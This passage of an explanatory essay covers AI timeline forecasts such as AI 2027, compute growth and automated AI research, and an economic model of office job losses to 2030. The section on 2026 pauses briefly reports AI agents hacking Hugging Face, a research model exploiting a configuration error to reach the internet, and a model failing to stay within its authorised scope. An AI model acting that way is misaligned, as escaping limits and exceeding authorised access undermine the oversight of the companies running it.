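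Of those five years, about two came from assuming that AI helps research less before it has fully automated coding. The old model did not account for software improvements tending to get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before that point. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need. The other two came from slower growth in compute and staff and from revised estimates, mostly of how horizons grow. So the critics were right that the model was unsound, although the project kept the superexponential curve. Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential would delay his own date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if horizons doubled every four months.

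The forecasters adjust the dates their model gives them. Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085, so the middle 80% of his forecast spans almost six decades.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend, and both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody knows the right value, and in December he had wondered whether a horizon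 of one month might be enough or whether 100 years would be needed.

Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of dating the automated coder in their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, reaching that level in the spring of 2028. But he also treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound for current uplift, and the same calculation from that starting point gives the spring of 2030.

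All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians moved slightly earlier. The agreement is weaker evidence because the forecasters chose the inputs with some idea of what dates to expect. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures. They also state that the dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed slowdown wouldn't count against the forecast.

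The forecasts changed much more twelve weeks later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a later milestone than the automated coder, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. That estimate is hard to check. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published version. The forecasters also warn that they wrote the update in a hurry and that it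 may contain modelling errors.

### Wargames and stories

Wargames can represent behaviour that equations can't easily capture, such as a president acting out of fear or a rival bluffing. People play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. The organisers describe a starting position, the players choose their moves, and a referee decides what happens next and moves the clock forward. The players often make decisions that a writer working alone wouldn't have thought of.

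Kokotajlo and colleagues name wargames among the things that informed *AI 2027*. Wargames are better evidence for how the scenario's committee might behave than for when its AI systems might arrive, because the referee usually sets the pace of AI progress. If the referee announces superhuman programmers in the sixth month, the players' reactions are not evidence of whether that date is realistic. Different players might also behave differently, and players who start a war don't face its real consequences. Organisers usually can't repeat a game often enough to estimate the chance of an unusual outcome.

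A writer who works forward one period at a time, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, needs a starting point, some trends and a lot of judgement. This method exposes gaps, because a writer who describes a million robots in 2029 has to explain who built the factories in 2028. But an early mistake affects everything that follows.

A scenario's dates can also become outdated before publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time it was published. Lifland also acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says specific ones are worth working out even when each is unlikely.

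The chance that a whole scenario comes true is found by multiplying the chances of its steps, as with the six links of the chain. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely.

Critics who multiply in this way often get too low a figure, because the steps in these scenarios aren't independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress is fast, which gives each step a 95% chance, and a 40% chance that it is slow, which gives each step a 57.5% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to about 49%, because fast progress makes every step more likely. Multiplying is correct, however, if each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

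The calculation also covers only one route to an outcome, while the question is usually whether the outcome will happen by any route. OpenBrain might fail and a competitor succeed, or office automation might come from cheap open models without a breakthrough in AI research. If two independent routes each had a 33% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 55%. Real routes share obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, so the chance would be lower than 55%, though still above 33% unless the second route works only when the first does.

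### How earlier dates have held up

Some of the oldest forecasts compared computers with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's survey of methods, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001. The project considers this a surprisingly good record. That seems premature, since Moravec's first prediction was wrong and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived. The forecasters can fairly claim that dates which once looked eccentric are now within the range that many people in the field take seriously.

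Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026 that he wrote in 2021. He says it was "basically entirely intuition-based". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who didn't notice its date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. The AI Futures Project also says it held up well. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo runs the project, so neither verdict is independent. People also tend to remember scenarios that proved accurate, and one success can't show how many similar attempts failed.

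*AI 2027* can be tested more strictly because it makes numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each of these into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. It took until October, about six months, which works out to a pace of about a third. Overall, they found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

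That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering method, averaging by category so that compute wouldn't dominate, which gave 58–66%.

The individual results were mixed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, they predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best was 74.5%.
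- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- The leading American companies were no more than about two months apart, not the three to nine months in the story.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

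In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the method of averaging. In the meantime, they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one that had missed, and the compute predictions for late 2025. They also left out the leading Chinese company's compute because they had too little data. Because of these changes, the rise from 65% doesn't reliably show that events have moved closer to the scenario's pace.

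The August update also lists some predictions that were plainly wrong. In the story, China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but as far as the forecasters know, it hasn't merged them. Security at the leading companies is worse than at the fictional OpenBrain, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI hasn't changed.

In August, the forecasters judged that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was well behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. In November, using METR's estimate from Anthropic, they calculated that it was five months ahead. Little of that reversal can reflect real change over twelve weeks. Most of it must come from better, or at least different, information about the speed-up, which outsiders can hardly observe and on which the rest of the scenario's timetable depends.

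## Computing power and AI systems that do AI research

How much AI can speed up AI research depends partly on how companies divide their chips between training models and running them. Training takes an enormous amount of computation and produces a model, a file of numbers that the company can copy as often as it likes. Running a copy, called *inference*, takes some computation for every word it reads or writes. A company can get better AI workers by using more compute for training, or more of them by using more compute for inference. The same chips can usually do both, so when a training run ends, the company can use them to run a great many copies of the new model.

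S&P Global (2026) estimates that suppliers of AI infrastructure earned $127 billion from training and $101 billion from inference in 2025. It expects inference revenue to overtake training revenue in 2027 and reach $532 billion in 2030. Such a shift would be expected under the scenarios, but also if ordinary chatbot use kept rising.

### How many workers a stock of chips could replace

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts a number of chips into an equivalent number of full-time workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do. It measures chips in *H100 equivalents*. One H100 equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It measures work in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The table applies the method to OpenAI in 2025. All the estimates are Epoch AI's, and the two values labelled "chosen" are round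 numbers from within its ranges.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | 480,000 H100 equivalents | Estimate, 44% of OpenAI's total |
| Calculations per day | 10²⁵ | Estimate, with chips working at 5–30% of full speed |
| Calculations per token | 500 billion | Chosen; the range for GPT-5 is 100–600 billion |
| Tokens per day | 20 trillion | 10²⁵ ÷ 500 billion |
| Tokens for one person's eight-hour day | 2.5 million | Chosen; the range is 0.8–8 million |
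| Full-time workers | 8 million | 20 trillion ÷ 2.5 million |

Epoch AI's own central figure is 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate of tokens per day is fairly reliable, because ChatGPT's message counts also imply about 20 trillion. The estimate of tokens needed to do a person's day of work is much less reliable, because it comes from METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour.

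If office work needs ten times as many tokens as assumed, perhaps because agents have to reread long files and check their own work, the estimate falls from 8 million workers to 800,000. If it needs a tenth as many, the estimate rises to 80 million, almost half the number of Americans with jobs. The lower token count has some basis, since it roughly matches a day of human thought at a normal speed of 380 words a minute. Dividing the same chips' computing power by the estimated computing speed of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

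*AI 2027* takes its computing power figures from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of its co-authors. Dean expects the leading company to run 600,000 AI researchers at the end of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second, about 50 times the speed of human thought. (The supplement's summary gives a million copies.) Together, the 600,000 would produce about 22 trillion tokens a day, hardly more than OpenAI's models did in 2025. The researchers in the scenario could therefore run on a plausible number of chips, but each token they produce would have to be worth far more than a token from GPT-5.

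The same uncertainty applies to electricity use. At Dean's figure of one kilowatt per H100 equivalent in 2024, the 8 million workers in the example would need about 60 watts each. A hundred million of them would need 6 gigawatts (GW), or 60 GW if their work took ten times as many tokens. All the world's AI chips needed just over 10 GW in January 2026. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, likewise finds that power does not immediately limit modest use of AI labour but could limit very rapid, large-scale deployment.

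### How fast compute is growing and what could slow it

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 2.25 times a year, with better chips multiplying the total by 1.35 and larger production by 1.65. The leading company's compute would grow faster, by 3.4 times a year, because its share of the total would also rise.

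The table compares these assumptions with later figures. The global figures come from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the figures for the leading companies come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

| Measure | Assumed in *AI 2027* | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | Over 15 million |
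| Power for that stock | 15 GW | Over 10 GW |
| Growth in a leading company's compute | 3.4 times a year | About 4 times in 2026 |
| Its spending on compute in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion at OpenAI |
| Its power in late 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW at OpenAI |

The world started 2026 with slightly fewer chips than the scenario assumed, but the leading companies are ahead of the scenario. The last two figures are plans that OpenAI disclosed, so they could still be delayed.

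Reaching 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 would take growth of about 2.6 times a year from January 2026. Estimates of the actual rate vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.3 times a year, while the *Compute Forecast* supplement to Europe 2031, a later scenario, gives about 2.2. The world would reach 100 million in August 2027 at the higher rate and in about June 2028 at the lower.

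The slowdown expected afterwards matters more than that ten-month gap. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in compute will fall to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the world can't build enough of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. At that rate, compute would take about three years to double. Dean also expected chip production to slow after 2027. If AI hasn't automated its own research by about 2030, growth in compute will contribute much less to progress in the years that follow, so a forecast that narrowly misses its date could end up far off.

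Until then, Dean considers the scarcest parts to be advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make by stacking memory chips. Scarcity raises prices, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommends an essay in his newsletter on why compute might become at least ten times as expensive in the coming years. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50–100 if an engineer does it and $1–10 if GPT-5 does. A tenfold rise in chip prices, passed on in full, would raise the AI's cost to $10–100 and remove much of the reason to replace the engineer.

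Connecting electricity quickly enough is a bigger problem than the total amount AI needs. Dean forecasts that AI will use 50 GW in the United States at the end of 2027. That is only about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity, but companies would have to connect most of it in two years. Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled in three years. That $85 billion is small compared with the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

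AI companies could run short of money before they run short of power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue, so a loss of investor confidence would slow them quickly. OpenAI's compute bill tripled to $50 billion in 2026. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2030, about an eighth of what the United States now produces in a year. Growth at the present rate can't last into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger.

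### When AI research would speed itself up

Better software can partly make up for scarce chips. If *software efficiency* (*A*) doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. As researchers raise *A*, developers can train better models with the same compute, and those models then help with the research. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this loop.

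The simplest case is one in which AI does all the research, and each doubling of *A* doubles the research it can do with the same chips. Progress then accelerates by itself only if each doubling of research input (*R*) yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. In symbols, with *g* for growth rates:

*r* = *g*(*A*) / *g*(*R*) > 1

This follows from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where λ measures how much extra research helps and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If *R* rises in step with *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which increases only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the *r* above.

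Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity in less than eight years, which is what economists mean by an intelligence explosion. If β is 1.25 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows. Real software would run into physical limits long before infinity, but there would still be a real difference between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

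AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by how much more capable models become when software efficiency rises, and by how much more research gets done when models become more capable. The product of all three must exceed 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The economists estimate that *r* is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point. In early 2025, Claude's benefit to Anthropic's engineers was close to nothing. After its score had risen 16 points, they reported that it made them four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. The economists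 conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, and help with engineering speeds up only part of research. But the 9% is an average over a period in which each point was probably becoming more valuable. The estimate of *r* matters just as much. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list finds that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that number, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold higher. It is reasonable to conclude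 that the loop is not yet sustaining itself, but that conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates.

### Experiments need chips too

The number of AI researchers can grow faster than the supply of chips on which they test their ideas. If every idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of researchers only lengthens the queue for chips. In a milder version of the objection, researchers and experiments can partly replace each other. Suppose, for illustration, that both matter equally, so that research input is the square root of the product of researchers and experiment compute. With the chips fixed, doubling the number of researchers would raise research input by only 41%, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

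Nobody knows how well extra thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure this as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal.

*AI 2027* accounts for the limited supply of chips for experiments. Dean forecasts that the leading company will raise the share of its compute used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, and will use only 6% to run AI researchers because more would leave too few chips for their experiments. Because the company's total compute also grows 60-fold, its experiments get about 500 times as much compute as in 2024. But the same forecast assumes that research will be 2,000 times as fast by then, so researchers would also have to learn much more from each experiment. This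 seems to be one of the most demanding assumptions in the scenario.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* counters that many improvements need few experiments. Developers can get more out of an existing model through better prompting, tools and other additions, many of which depend mainly on clever people thinking. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could speed up that thinking even with a fixed stock of chips.

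AI systems that do AI research might not make training much more efficient. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, even eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the easy parts are done. They also cite evidence that past algorithms brought larger gains to large training runs than to small ones. If so, new algorithms may not have their full effect until more training compute is available.

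Even if the acceleration lasts, it might be limited to work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI would then improve at an ordinary pace at work that is harder to judge, and a company could have AI systems that were superb at research but mediocre at running a sales team. But narrow systems might discover methods that improve AI at all kinds of work, such as ways for a model to learn on the job.

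### What the companies report about AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed figures so far. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the six-level scale used, which Epoch AI developed. At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which it worked with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

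Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: AI companies have no standard method for such ratings, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Still, the rise in Claude's share from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring, unless the scoring changed.

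However, the index measures the share of work, not its speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend points to AI that designs its own successor "given enough compute", but that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

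OpenAI made a comparable claim in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. An intern of this kind is a big step beyond a coding assistant, but people still set the company's research priorities, and the AI Futures Project treats the skill of choosing which problems to work on as a separate, later milestone.

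Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's use of one because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. The estimate discussed earlier, that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld to avoid helping other developers had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

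AI can double the pace of research while progress still depends on adding chips and staff every year. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue after a company stopped adding them. To tell whether it is, outsiders would need figures that companies rarely publish, above all how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking such quantities, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, because benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated.

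### Pauses and agreements in 2026

Most of these calculations assume that companies go as fast as they can, but in 2026 companies sometimes chose not to. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI. The company also extended its monitoring of AI agents, which takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, about a sixth fewer agents could run.

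OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

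The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If task length doubles every four months, OpenAI would have lost only about a fifth of a doubling, even if all its progress had stopped for that time. Rivals could continue during the pauses. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, but the companies didn't stop together.

Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model from customers delays its effect on their jobs but has much less effect on AI research, because the company can still use the model internally and may have more chips free for that research.

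Governments have done less than the companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Four days earlier, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Under the deal in *AI 2040*, by contrast, all training stops while inspectors count the chips.

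Some people inside the industry support stronger measures. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had already rejected new rules and called fears about the technology "a hoax". Without such tools, a government could order a halt to training but would struggle to confirm that a rival had also stopped. A limit on chips would be easier to check than a limit on research, and it would slow both training runs and the experiments AI researchers depend on.

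## From capable AI agents to lost office jobs

AI research could become ten times as fast without any accountants losing their jobs. Whether office jobs disappear depends on which tasks agents can do, how demand changes for the tasks they can't do, and how easily displaced workers find other work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines these factors in a *task model* of the American economy up to 2030, which treats production as a large number of tasks performed by either people or machines. The three scenarios run through the model, called modest, substantial and extreme, are conditional projections with no probabilities attached.

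The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to the company that sells Claude, so it has an interest in the results. Anthropic gains if customers and investors expect AI to do a lot of office work, and loses if voters decide the technology is too disruptive to allow. One of the model's inputs also comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. But the paper includes every equation, and an online tool lets anyone replace the company's assumptions with their own.

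### What goes into the model

Workers in the model fall into two groups, and AI affects only those in *cognitive* occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. The second group contains all other workers, from electricians to cooks.

Five inputs describe the AI:

- **Tasks affected** is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can help with or do. It was 14% in mid-2026.
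- **Spread** is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. The starting value is 10%.
- **Gain per task** is how much more productive AI makes the work it touches.
- **Share automated** is the part of AI use in which AI does the work outright instead of helping a worker.
- **New tasks created** is the amount of new work for people that appears for each unit of work automated.

Two further inputs describe frictions in the labour market. One is how effective a job search is outside the worker's own group of occupations compared with inside it. The other is how quickly employers advertise the extra jobs in growing occupations.

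| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Spread | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing jobs advertised each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

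Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario. Multiplying that share by the gain per task and by labour's 60% share of income gives roughly the rise in productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital). In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. GDP rises by more than 3% because firms also buy more machines.

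Some of these inputs are more cautious than the scenarios' names suggest. An earlier analysis of conversations with Claude put the gain at about fivefold, while the extreme scenario uses only 2.2 times. Korinek and colleagues preferred the smaller gains found in field trials, which seems right, since people choose what to ask Claude about. The 14% for tasks affected is also conservative, because it counts assistance at half weight and excludes tasks people rarely use Claude for. But assuming no new tasks is pessimistic, since in the estimates the economists cite, new tasks offset about half of automated ones between 1987 and 2017, and nearly all of them in the 40 years before.

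### What comes out

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
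| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Based on American employment in October, the extreme scenario would remove about 22 million cognitive jobs in three and a half years, or roughly half a million a month. The substantial scenario would remove about 4 million. Even in the extreme scenario, which is Anthropic's worst case, nearly four-fifths of cognitive jobs remain at the start of 2030. Change is much faster in *AI 2027*, where human workers are becoming obsolete by then.

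The three scenarios differ little until after 2027 because they start from the same figures for how many tasks AI affects and how widely people use it. Today's calm labour market is therefore consistent with all three. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities and use are growing, though an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs.

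In the extreme scenario AI is involved in about half of the work that cognitive workers did in 2025, yet only about a fifth of their jobs disappear. To see why, imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 units of work, 62 of them cognitive. AI automates 27 units and makes another 3 quicker, which together frees about 28 workers. That leaves 72 units for people, of which 34 are cognitive. If the 100 workers spread themselves evenly over what remains, 48 of them end up in cognitive jobs. The number has fallen from 62 to 48, or by 23%, because many of the people whose tasks AI took over now do other cognitive work. (The simulated fall is slightly smaller, since lower pay preserves some office jobs.)

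That reallocation takes time, and most of the unemployment comes from the delay. In normal times, about 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive occupations. Korinek and colleagues argue that this move would be harder if a great many people attempted it at once, before other employers had created the jobs they were looking for. This is plausible, but no past episode is similar enough to estimate how much harder it would be.

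### Lost jobs or lower pay

How much of the harm comes as unemployment rather than lower pay depends on how quickly office pay falls when demand for office workers falls, which nobody knows well. The table above assumes that half of any gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes within a year. If pay adjusted instantly, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario would be 42% lower than without AI, but cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%. If a tenth of the gap closed each year, cognitive wages would be 3% *higher* than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

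Forecasts of mass unemployment and forecasts of collapsing salaries can therefore describe the same technology. Someone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss a collapse in salaries.

The effect on average pay depends heavily on how easily the economy can add machines. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 10% higher than without AI. They would be 30% higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at the present rate of return, and 9% lower if capital were much harder to expand. Automation creates a need for more equipment, and if equipment is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, partly at the expense of wages. The shortage of advanced chips that might slow AI progress in the late 2020s could therefore make any progress that occurs worse for workers.

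Under the main assumptions, total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, so almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI. But in a variant with moderate AI progress, scarce capital and no new tasks, the same protection would use up 84% of the gain in GDP.

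### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They then predicted how much people would use AI for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

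The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. Other median forecasts are that people will use AI for 40% of what it can do, that it will cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third, and that a displaced worker will need about eight months to find new work. Opinions vary widely. For example, 39% of respondents expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% say it never will.

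When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, almost exactly the substantial scenario. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment, so these figures are not the public's predictions. The calculation includes only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. It also takes four settings from the substantial scenario, including the number of new tasks, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

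The answers about capability are inconsistent. Respondents in cognitive occupations expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the tasks that fill 27% of their own working hours, but their answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71%. If the lower figure is right, AI will affect about 17% of all work, which is less than in the modest scenario. Respondents may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know things about those jobs that the list of eight tasks leaves out.

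### Why the last tasks matter most

All these results depend on the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. A value below 1 means that one task's output is a poor substitute for another's. For example, a hospital that can write discharge letters for free still needs nurses.

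A simplified version of their production function shows how much this matters. Output *Y* depends on the amount *yᵢ* of each task:

*Y* = [ Σ *ωᵢ*^(1/σ) × *yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *ωᵢ* is the task's share of spending, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose labour is the only scarce input and each worker can produce one unit of any task. If *L* workers are divided among the tasks in proportion to spending, *yᵢ* is *ωᵢL* and output per worker is 1.

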